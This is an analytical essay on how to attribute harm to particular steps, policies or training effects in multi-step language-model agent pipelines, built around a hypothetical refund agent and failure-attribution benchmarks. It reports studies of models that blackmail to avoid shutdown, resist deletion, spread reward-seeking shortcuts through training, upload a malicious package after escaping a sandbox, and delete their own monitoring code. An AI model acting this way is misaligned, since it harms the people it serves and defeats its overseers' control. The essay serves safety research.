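Reruns can remove the correlation that comes from a shared input. The investigator uses the same request throughout but forces a flawed plan in one set of reruns and a sound plan in another, so the request no longer determines the plan. Any difference in harm then comes from the plan's effect on later steps through the context. The model's weights cannot explain the difference either, because they are the same in both sets, but this also means the comparison does not show what another model would have done.

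Measuring how a model's weights affect the outcome through each kind of step requires changing the weights, which can be done for one kind of step at a time. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching, before and after reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. The trained and untrained versions of an agent produced a single run together, with each version controlling some of four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Testing all 16 assignments of versions to roles gives the Shapley value of each role's training.

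Training improved accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, and query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In smaller models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the gain depended on reasoning and the decision to search improving together. In larger models, or those that already gave well-formatted answers, answer extraction accounted for more of the gain. These values measure what training changed, so a role can score near zero and still be essential to every run.

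Some researchers look for the responsible part inside the model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation inside the AI that affects its actions, and defines the pattern's influence as the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for them. In the second version of the pipeline, the tendency to misread ambiguous requests might be a pattern that led to both the flawed plan and the harmful action. Testing that would require changing the pattern without changing the rest of the model, which is much harder than replacing a message.

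### One reward for the whole run

Training links steps in ways that cannot be seen in any single run. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the only reward comes at the end of the run, and every token gets the same signal. Zhang points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one software-engineering set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns per run.

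If the company rewarded the refund pipeline for every run without harm, 88% of runs would earn the reward. About one in seven of those runs contains a harmful action that the checker blocked, and training would reinforce that action along with the rest of the run. Harmful actions would still become rarer on average, because only half of them lead to a reward. But a better checker would weaken this effect, and with a perfect one every run would earn the same reward, so training would not discourage harmful actions.

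Training can also change how often a model takes steps that have no effect on the outcome. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several runs from the same prompt and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If one run in a group of four ends in harm and gets a reward of 0, while the other three get 1, the average is 0.75. Every step in the three good runs then gets a signal of +0.25, and every step in the bad run gets −0.75. Suppose each plan also has a 50% chance of opening with an apology that has no effect. The signals for the apology cancel only if all four plans contain one or none does, which happens in one group out of eight. In the other seven, the update makes apologies slightly more or less common.

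The two directions are equally likely, so these pushes average out to zero over many groups. The shared signal therefore adds noise without a built-in bias towards apologies. But a training run has a limited number of groups, so two training runs can end with different habits by chance. If a harmless habit and a harmful one often appeared in the same rewarded runs, both may have become more common, and someone comparing the two resulting models would find the habits correlated.

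### How a trait spreads to other steps

The same weights serve every step, so an update made because of one step also changes others, and this effect need not average out. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) contains an equation for it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers whole runs, or trajectories, and in simplified form the change in the probability of trajectory i is

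Δπ(i) = η × π(i) × Σⱼ π(j) × Kᵢⱼ × Aⱼ

Here η is the learning rate, Aⱼ is how much better trajectory j did than expected, and Kᵢⱼ measures how much an update based on j carries over to i. If K were zero for every pair of different trajectories, training would change only the behaviour that earned the reward. If K is positive, rewarding a planner for confident plans could make the same model a more confident checker, even if nobody rewarded or penalised its checks.

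Reinforcement learning may change a model in a concentrated way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single dominant direction of change in the weights accounts for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning, across eight models and seven training algorithms. This is consistent with many behaviours changing together, but the measurements are of reasoning performance, so they don't show whether a bad habit would change along with the others.

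Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make some traits more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The paper also checks the framework against real training runs.

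An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get a high score instead of just doing the task. Each run in the toy model either includes this reasoning or does not, and when the reasoning becomes more common in one environment, it also becomes slightly more common in similar ones. Training in many environments therefore reinforces a general strategy more than a trick that works in only one. With more environments, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over in the simulations. That result depends on the general strategy giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as the local tricks. The post presents its conclusion as a hypothesis and describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic.

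Traits sometimes spread in practice. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered. Undesirable traits can spread too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in four controlled environments that a hidden shortcut could become more common while the model's normal score stayed the same or rose, and that some shortcuts spread through further training.

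Reward-seeking is less certain to appear. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of a model in one training run were more inclined to please their grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One small replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that every pipeline trained on outcomes has become reward-seeking.

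A bad refund is hard to investigate when its cause lies in training, which happened before the run began. If the checker approves too readily because training rewarded the same model for being confident as a planner, the trace shows an inadequate check but not its cause.

### Treating an action as evidence

A model's earlier steps can also mislead it in a way that depends on how it learned. In *Shaking the Foundations*, Ortega and colleagues (2021) argued that a sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence, can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world.

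Suppose half of all orders qualify for a refund. Human staff, who can see the purchase record, approve 90% of the orders that qualify and 10% of those that don't, so 90% of the orders they approve qualify. A model learns from transcripts of their work, which leave out the purchase record, and then takes over the job. Without the record, it can only approve half of the orders at random, to match how often the staff did, so an order it approves has a 50% chance of qualifying. But if it goes on predicting as though staff had written the approval, it will proceed as if the chance were 90%. It might tell the customer that the purchase has been confirmed, or skip a later check.

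In intervention notation, P(qualifies | approve) is 0.9 and P(qualifies | do(approve)) is 0.5. The purchase record is a common cause in the training data because it influences both the staff's approval and what happens afterwards. Once the model chooses the action itself, the record no longer influences the approval. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting errors "auto-suggestive delusions". They propose that the model update its beliefs on what it observes, such as a tool's reply, and treat its own actions as interventions that give no evidence about the hidden facts. A model can learn to do this if it takes its own actions during training and a teacher shows it what an expert would have done in the same position.

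Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, show that conditional probabilities and probabilities under intervention agree when the learner sees everything that influenced the choice of action. For example, an athlete who learns from experience knows when an injury affected both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring, but a coach who learns by watching may not know about the injury and could misjudge how useful shooting is. Similarly, a system that imitates human drivers can go wrong if the drivers were reacting to a tail light that its sensors do not detect.

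A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own actions is in the athlete's position. If it approved orders at random and saw half of them turn out badly, it would learn the correct rate of 50%. This is guaranteed only if the learner takes into account everything the policy saw. In the second version of the refund pipeline, a critic that scored plans without reading the customer's request would rate flawed plans 28 points more harmful than average, although the plans have no effect. Schulte and Poupart also exclude hindsight questions, such as whether a player who passed and failed to score would have scored by shooting. Answering those requires a causal model even when the agent learned from its own experience.

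*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) examines a related mistake. A sequence model asked for actions that lead to success picks each one as if its later actions would come from the training data. In the paper's example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest path. The ridge leads to a fork where one branch always succeeds and the other ends in a chasm, while the forest path succeeds three quarters of the time. The model picks as if the choice at the fork were random, in which case the ridge would succeed half of the time, so it prefers the forest by 60% to 40%. But the model would always take the safe branch at the fork, so the ridge is the better choice. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining a model on its own actions reduces this inconsistency and improves its results.

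These mathematical results concern small decision problems and don't establish how often current agents make either mistake. The finding that models err more after reading errors in their own history is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' argument, but simple imitation of the earlier text could also produce it. Where the mistake does occur, one step really does influence another through the context, and replacing the approval and rerunning the later steps would reveal that influence.

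### Errors that different models share

Using a different model for each step removes the shared weights, but it does not make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed.

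Raw agreement is a poor measure of such similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they still agree 82% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) therefore counts only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The study also found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by giving every scorer the same answers, so any difference in scores must come from the scorers. But its two model judges come from the same family, so a bias common to that family would not show up as a disagreement.

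Separate models can acquire the same fault by learning from the same teacher model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained on example answers that another model had written. Two of the traits were confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, while leaving those prompts out of the training data did not. A company that buys its planner and its checker from different suppliers could therefore still get two models that share a source of error.

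### Two checkers that miss the same things

The cost of shared errors is easiest to see when a company adds a second checker and pays a refund only if both approve. Each checker misses half of the harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 25%, and harm falls from 12% of runs to 6%. If they miss exactly the same actions, both miss 50%, and the second checker prevents nothing. In between, with m for each checker's miss rate and ρ for the correlation between their misses,

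chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 37.5%, and harm in 9% of runs.

Two checks by the same model can be correlated even with fresh random draws, because the same harmful actions are hard to recognise each time. Suppose half of the harmful actions are easy to recognise, and the checker misses 10% of those and 90% of the rest, or half overall. Two checks would both miss 1% of the easy cases (10% × 10%) and 81% of the hard ones (90% × 90%), which is 41% of all harmful actions. With ten checks, about 17% would get past every one, compared with 0.1% if the misses were independent.

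A second model with the opposite strengths, which misses 90% of the cases that are easy for the first and 10% of the hard ones, would reduce the joint miss rate to 9%. That is lower than if the two models' misses were independent, even though the second model also misses half of the harmful actions when tested alone. The relevant measure for choosing a second checker is therefore its miss rate on the actions the first one missed, which here is 18% for the different model and 82% for a second reading by the same model.

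## Policies that would reach the outcome by another step

Some agents retry when they are blocked. In a new version of the refund pipeline, the acting step resubmits any refund that the checker blocks, up to five tries in all, and the checker misses a harmful refund half the time on each try. If the misses are independent, a harmful refund chosen by the acting step goes out with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%, compared with 50% for a single try. If the misses are correlated, retries succeed less often.

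In the run to be explained, the first try gets through. If the checker had blocked it, four tries would have remained, and the refund would still have gone out with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%, or about 94%. Cases like this suggest an argument that no single step was responsible:

1. A step is responsible for an outcome only if the outcome would have been less likely without it.
2. A persistent policy makes up for the loss of any one step.
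3. So no single step of a persistent policy is responsible for the outcome.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is hard to accept because the first try did send the refund. Either a premise is false or something other than a step is responsible for it.

### How much a persistent policy makes up for

The second premise is only approximately true, and how close it comes depends on how many tries are left:

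| Try that got through | Chance of harm if the checker had blocked it |
|---|---|
| first | 93.75% |
| second | 87.5% |
| third | 75% |
| fourth | 50% |
| fifth | 0% |

If the fifth try got through, it was a but-for cause, however persistent the policy. For the first try, the probability of necessity is 6.25%. This figure doesn't depend on the choice of structural equations, because harm is certain once a try gets through, which makes Tian and Pearl's upper and lower bounds equal. The argument therefore shows that an early success has little responsibility rather than none.

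The changes in probability during the run give a similar result. If the first try succeeds, it raises the chance of harm from 96.9% to 100%, or by 3.1 points, whereas the same success by an agent with only one try would add 50. If the first four tries fail and the fifth succeeds, the changes are −3.1, −6.25, −12.5, −25 and +50 points, which also add up to 3.1. The total is the same whichever try succeeds. The other 96.9 points come from the harmful choice, the checker's miss rate and the policy of trying again, all of which were in place before the first try. Shapley values would divide the same 3.1 points.

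### Keeping the later steps as they were

The first premise is false if "responsible" means "an actual cause". The acting step did not try again after the first try got through. If we hold that fact fixed and block the first try, no refund goes out. The first try is therefore an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, like the first dose from the assassin who would have poisoned the water twice.

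This verdict is correct about what sent the money, but it is a poor guide to prevention because an acting step that gives up after one block would get the same verdict. Blocking the first attempt would have prevented the harm with such a step, but it would have made little difference here.

In most agent runs, it also makes little sense to keep the later steps fixed after changing an earlier one. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action web-browsing agents chose and let them continue. At each of the next three steps, the agents chose the same action as in the original run only 22–28% of the time. After one step, the pages they reached shared only about half their words with the original pages. Replaying the original clicks on these pages would test a run the agent would never produce.

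### Counting all the tries as one cause

Another reply, that the steps caused the outcome together, would make the joint cause consist of one try and four occasions on which the acting step did nothing. Preventing the harm would require blocking the first try and then stopping the acting step at each of its four remaining chances, but those four tries never happened. Two checkers can jointly cause a bad refund when either approval would have been enough, but in that case both approvals happened.

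With no limit on the number of tries, the list would never end. Its items have only one thing in common: the same policy would have tried again at each of them. The list therefore describes the policy indirectly.

### Changing the policy instead of a step

It is simpler to intervene on the policy itself. The table gives the chance of harm once the acting step has chosen a harmful refund:

| Intervention | Chance of harm |
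|---|---|
| none | 96.9% |
| the checker blocks the first try | 93.75% |
| the acting step gives up after one block | 50% |
| the acting step never submits the refund | 0% |

The second row fixes one event but keeps the rule for choosing later actions. The third and fourth rows replace that rule, which changes what the acting step would do in every situation the rule covers. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) represents this difference with two kinds of node in a causal graph. Object-level nodes stand for particular decisions and outcomes, and mechanism nodes stand for the rules that produce them, including policies.

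The effect of a policy depends on the alternative it is compared with. The persistent policy adds 46.9 points of harm compared with giving up after one block, and 96.9 compared with never submitting the refund. A developer should choose an alternative that the company could deploy, since a refund agent that never issues refunds is useless.

### Whether the other agents know

When one agent's policy changes, the others may change theirs in response. Carey and colleagues analyse this with causal games, which are causal graphs containing several agents with their own goals. In their example, a helper agent gives feedback to a learning agent, and someone modifies the helper so that it always approves.

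If the helper is changed to always approve, the learning agent's behavior may depend on whether it knows about the change. If it does not know, it keeps its old policy. Carey and colleagues write this as an intervention on the helper's decision, do(D = always approve), made after the agents have settled on their policies. If the learning agent does know, the intervention is on the helper's policy, do(π = always approve), and the learning agent can choose a new policy in response.

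The same distinction applies when a company changes its checker to approve everything. In the original pipeline, 24% of actions are harmful, so harm would rise from 12% to 24% of runs if the acting step behaved as before. If the acting step adjusted to the change, it might become more careful, causing harm in perhaps 10% of runs, or less careful, causing harm in perhaps 40%.

A language model with fixed weights can respond to the change only if something in its context reveals it. But if the company keeps training the acting step alongside the new checker, the acting step's policy can adapt without that information. Rerunning the pipeline with the new checker and the old acting step would therefore not predict what happens after retraining.

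### Removing an idea that comes back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of persistence in the written reasoning of single models, treating each sentence as a step. It used a fictional scenario from earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to reveal the affair.

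The researchers took 80 reasoning traces that led to blackmail, 20 from each of four open models. They had each model continue its own traces 100 times from just before every sentence. A language model then sorted the responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

Their first measure of a sentence's importance came from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*:

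importance = D[p(outcome | a different sentence) ‖ p(outcome | the original sentence)]

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The measure counts only continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, because a paraphrase does not change the step.

On mathematics problems, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. Calculations seemed to matter most when they forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, but earlier sentences may already have determined which calculations the model would do. The work on the "commitment boundary" also forced immediate answers, so the boundary may come later than the sentence that decided the answer.

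In the blackmail scenario, this measure made all kinds of sentence look about equally important. One problem is that a model can lose a sentence and express the same idea a few lines later, which is what the second premise of the persistence argument describes. Macar and colleagues therefore measured each sentence's resilience:

1. Continue the reasoning from just before the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
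3. If the match is close enough, add one to the count and repeat from just before the matching sentence.
4. Otherwise, stop. The count is the resilience.

They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. This applies the "whole set of steps" reply by treating a sentence and its later restatements as one cause.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the least resilient kind of sentence in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them entirely barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the divergence is measured with natural logarithms and the two outcomes are about equally likely, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome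 more.

The planning result is partly built into the measure, because reasoning that never contains a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to end in blackmail. The researchers also selected continuations in which the idea did not return, rather than preventing its return, so those continuations may differ from the rest in other ways. Such differences would matter less for the self-preservation result, because they would more easily create an apparent effect than hide a real one. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on blackmail.

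Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether models try to preserve themselves. A model could have that tendency without writing it down. The prompt may also matter more than any one sentence of the reasoning. It told the assistant to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. That instruction can influence every sentence, and it remains in place when a researcher removes one of them. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues found that removing the instruction cut blackmail by a different model, Claude Opus 4.1, from 86% to 18%.

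### Many small pushes

A single step can also have little effect because many steps each contribute slightly. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the trace into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 answers after each addition.

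The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the trace was copied. The hint also made the model write "Wait", a common sign that it is reconsidering, 30% less often. The steps here add up to a large effect, unlike the tries in the refund run, but no single sentence explains the wrong answer, and removing any one sentence would not prevent it.

### Sentences the model would write itself

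Testing a step usually means replacing it, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in other contexts. They compared these "off-policy" insertions with "on-policy" ones, made by resampling the model at that point and keeping sentences with the intended meaning.

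Off-policy insertions mostly had effects near zero. On-policy insertions had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. In the text immediately after the insertion, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones. But it changed its plan at nearly the same rate, 64.7% for handwritten sentences and 67.4% for resampled ones, so the immediate reaction explains only part of the difference in outcomes.

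In a presentation of the work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) suggested that off-policy text triggers error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a sentence that doesn't fit. In one example, the model ignored the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative", which followed a speculative idea about getting the executive's passcode, led the model to consider emailing the board instead. The resampled sentence clearly refers to the passcode idea, so its greater effect may come from its meaning in context as well as from who wrote it.

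The pattern does not hold on mathematics problems, where the model ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

These results matter whenever an engineer tests a pipeline by inserting a sound plan that the planner would never write. If the acting step ignores the plan because it looks out of place, the test will underestimate how much a sound plan would help.

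### Persistence in agents that use tools

In a 2026 security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic investigated by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from chosen actions.

One set of reruns began just before the model committed to the upload. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of reruns without added evidence that it was real, and in about 88% with it. But it acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of reruns in both cases. As with the self-preservation sentences, a large change in the model's text had little effect on its actions.

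When a line stated unambiguously that a host was on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by its original route. However, in 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The policy was persistent, but far less so than that of the refund agent with five tries, and the search for a simulated route suggests that the warning influenced the model.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it is already following it. If so, the earlier steps are partly responsible for the model's persistence, and its policy alone does not fully explain it. The experiment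 does not separate the effect of those steps from the effect of the reminder being further back.

A single run can also be misleading about a policy. In a related incident, another Anthropic model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns. All of these reruns provide limited evidence, because a Claude model simulated the tools' replies in the longer ones, and the harmful actions already in the transcript may have made further ones more likely.

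*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in scenarios where a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown. It counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason. Self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when the agent faced deletion and in 12% when it faced restriction. This result at first seems to conflict with *Thought Branches*.

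The consequences for the agent therefore made a substantial difference in these scenarios, whereas sentences about survival made almost none in the blackmail scenario. These results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues changed the situation that every step responds to, while Macar and colleagues removed one kind of sentence and left the situation unchanged. The studies also used different models and measured different behaviour.

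### Repairing a step or changing the policy

Attributing the refund to the policy explains why blocking the first try would have made so little difference. It also means that an agent's readiness to try again increases its measured responsibility instead of reducing it.

The policy is the same in every run, so it cannot explain why one refund went out on the first try and another on the fifth. It also doesn't show which step a developer should repair. Retraining the model to be less persistent could make it give up on legitimate refunds and could change other behaviour, since all its steps use the same weights.

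One can also attribute an outcome to a kind of step that recurs across runs. Macar and colleagues did this for a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of each résumé, grouped similar sentences, and estimated each group's average effect on the decision. For one résumé, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. These averages give developers specific patterns to look for, though the patterns may not hold in any particular run.

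A developer can test a failed run by changing one decision and seeing whether the failure returns. *ToolAnchor* (2026) applies this test to agents' tool-use runs, using only the information available at that step to choose the alternatives. If the run now tends to succeed, that step is a good place to fix the problem. If the agent usually fails in the same way again, the developer has to look at the policy or at something all the routes share.

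The right remedy also depends on why the agent acted. In an example from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a model deletes code that monitors its actions. If the model was confused, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter.

In the refund pipeline, all five tries go through the same checker, so the company could make the checker's first refusal final. This would reduce the chance of harm after a harmful choice from 96.9% to 50% without retraining the acting step. It would work only if the acting step could not send the money without going through the checker.

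## Finding the responsible step in failure logs

Rerunning a pipeline takes time and a safe copy of everything it can change, so developers usually start diagnosing a failed run by reading its log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could diagnose failures from logs. They published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, in each of which human experts had marked one responsible agent and one responsible step.

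In each of the benchmark's 184 runs, a team of language-model agents failed to answer a question that required work such as browsing the web or reading files. The hand-crafted subset contains 58 runs of up to 130 steps from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. The other 126 runs form the algorithm-generated subset. They have at most ten steps and come from teams that a program assembled for each question.

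Each method is given the question and the log, and its step-level accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the exact step the experts marked. The most accurate method Zhang and colleagues tried had GPT-4o read the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it detected. Its step-level accuracy was 14.2%, averaged over both subsets and over tests with and without access to the question's correct answer. Picking steps at random would have averaged 11.6%. Naming the right agent was easier, and GPT-4o did so in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once.

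Those scores are out of date. As of October 2026, the best published method that works without being given the correct answer was EMFA, introduced in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). It identified the step experts had marked in 32.8% of the hand-crafted runs and 50.0% of the algorithm-generated ones, or about 82 of the 184 runs overall. How meaningful that result is depends on what the experts were asked to mark and how well they could determine it.

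### Which step counts as responsible

In Who&When, the responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with the mistake at step t corrected. Then

step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

and the label goes to the smallest such t. In the refund run where all three steps went wrong, the action and the check are but-for causes and the plan probably is too. The plan comes first, so this rule names the plan.

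The formula assumes that the corrected run has one definite outcome, but if chance events are redrawn, a sound plan still leads to harm 5% of the time. If "saved" means saved for certain, the plan fails the test and the rule selects the action instead. If chance events stay as they were in the original run, a sound plan would have saved it with a probability of at least 87.5%, but the log doesn't record those events.

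Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this can make an irrelevant mistake count as the decisive error. Suppose the pipeline began with a greeting that misspelled the customer's name. If we correct the spelling and then make every later step correct, the run succeeds, so the misspelling would be the decisive error. Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold after the correction, which is more sensible, but the result may again depend on luck.

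*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the responsible step in its benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. In the refund run, the chance of harm is 40% after the plan, 50% after the action and 100% after the check, so the check is the responsible step under this rule. The paper gives a very similar case, in which one agent makes up a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it. It labels the verifier's step as responsible because the system could still have recovered until then.

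"Inevitable" makes sense here only if later steps could still turn out differently. If we treat the run's random outcomes as fixed from the start, the bad refund was inevitable before the planner produced any output.

Shah's point of commitment, the latest step at which a redraw still makes a difference, is also the check. To see why the two rules agree, let pₜ be the chance of failure just after step t. Redrawing step t gives a failure chance of pₜ₋₁, so a redraw can make a difference only if pₜ₋₁ < 1. The latest such step is also the first with pₜ = 1, because a certain failure stays certain.

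Shah's method and TraceElephant's annotators can still identify different steps in practice, because Shah estimates the chances of harm from a limited number of reruns, whereas the annotators consider what each agent was supposed to do. If a broken checker approved everything, any harmful action would be certain to cause harm, and reruns would identify the action as the responsible step. An annotator who expects the checker to catch such errors would still mark the check.

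| Rule | Step named in the refund run | What it assumes about chance |
|---|---|---|
| earliest step whose correction saves the run | plan | the corrected run has one definite outcome |
| earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable | check | later steps could still go either way |
| latest step at which a redraw makes a difference | check | each step could have come out differently under its own policy |

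Some failures have no step that meets the Who&When definition. If a run includes two bad refunds, one of $500 and one of $20, correcting either one leaves the other in place, so the run still fails. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most, which here is the $500 refund.

Their way of estimating this reduction can give yet another answer. A model corrects every step up to a chosen point, keeps the later steps as they were, and simulates the result. In the refund run, correcting only the plan leaves the original harmful action and missed check in place, so the run still ends in harm. The outcome improves only when the action is corrected too, so the method attributes the improvement to the action. It has the familiar problem of holding later steps fixed after changing the step they responded to.

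Scores on benchmarks with different rules are therefore not comparable. On runs like this one, a method that always identified the plan as the responsible step would score well on Who&When and poorly on TraceElephant, even though its ability to analyze the failure was the same.

### Language models as judges

The simplest methods give the log to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues tried showing the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. All three methods got worse as logs got longer, and their accuracy at identifying the exact step was close to zero on the longest logs.

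The prompt caused some of GPT-4o's errors in finding the responsible step. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the instructions the human annotators had followed. With the correct answer supplied, these two changes raised GPT-4o's step-level accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 6% to 24%. The model had presumably been miscounting the steps or looking for a different kind of mistake from the one the annotators had marked.

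Judges also tend to choose the place where an error becomes visible. *Who Broke the System?* found that verification agents were among those that automated methods most often blamed wrongly. They were also among the agents the experts most often held responsible, so a judge can't ignore them.

Steps can also be scored without a judge. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score each step by how much more probable reinforcement learning made it, using the log of the ratio of the step's probability after that training to its probability before. A low score suggests a bad step. They report step-level accuracy close to that of a method trained specifically for the task.

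### Models trained on labelled failures

AgenTracer is a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to find the step responsible for a failure. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgenTracer's training examples come from replaying failed runs with changes and from deliberately inserting faults into runs. When developers insert a fault, they know which step they damaged, but the fault may not closely resemble the mistakes agents make on their own.

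It is unclear how well AgenTracer's training transfers. Its published score on the algorithm-generated runs is 37.3%, but when *Who Broke the System?* tested the method with four other base models on some of those runs, the best result was 11.9%. The difference could come from the base models, the smaller test set or the details of the reimplementation.

Jiang and colleagues train a much more specialised model, which treats the steps before and after a suspect step separately. Earlier steps help show whether the suspect step was wrong, and later ones show what it led to. On TracerTraj, another collection of labelled failures, the model found the right step 63.3% of the time, compared with 22.4% for AgenTracer. TracerTraj's labels come from an automated process, so this score can't be compared with those on Who&When.

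### Dependency graphs

A log lists steps in the order they happened, but step 19 may depend on step 4 and not on step 18. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a method that has a language model rebuild these dependencies before it looks for the error.

The model divides the run into subtasks and records each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results. It then writes a checklist for each subtask that includes the goal, the conditions that had to hold beforehand and the evidence the agent should have checked. CHIEF works backwards from the end of the run, marks the subtasks that fail their checklists, and narrows the search within each one to agents and then to steps.

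This leaves several candidate steps, some of which only passed on an earlier error. If a step received bad information, CHIEF traces the information back to the point where it went wrong. It rules out any step whose error a later step repaired. When agents get stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if it kept repeating the same instruction after being told of errors. If the planner tried new approaches and the results stayed bad, CHIEF attributes the failure to the agent that carried out the instructions.

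On the hand-crafted runs, with the correct answer supplied, adding the graph raised step-level accuracy from 5% to 19%, and adding the checklists and the screening of suspected steps raised it further to 29%. The procedure depends on the model drawing the graph correctly. If the graph includes a dependency that doesn't exist, CHIEF can follow it to the wrong step.

### Error propagation, worked through

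EMFA also builds a graph, but it tracks how the error moves through the graph before choosing any suspects. Suppose the refund pipeline's task is to refund a purchase if the customer made it within the past 30 days, but the customer made it four months ago. The planner writes that the purchase is recent enough, the acting step orders the refund, and the checker approves it.

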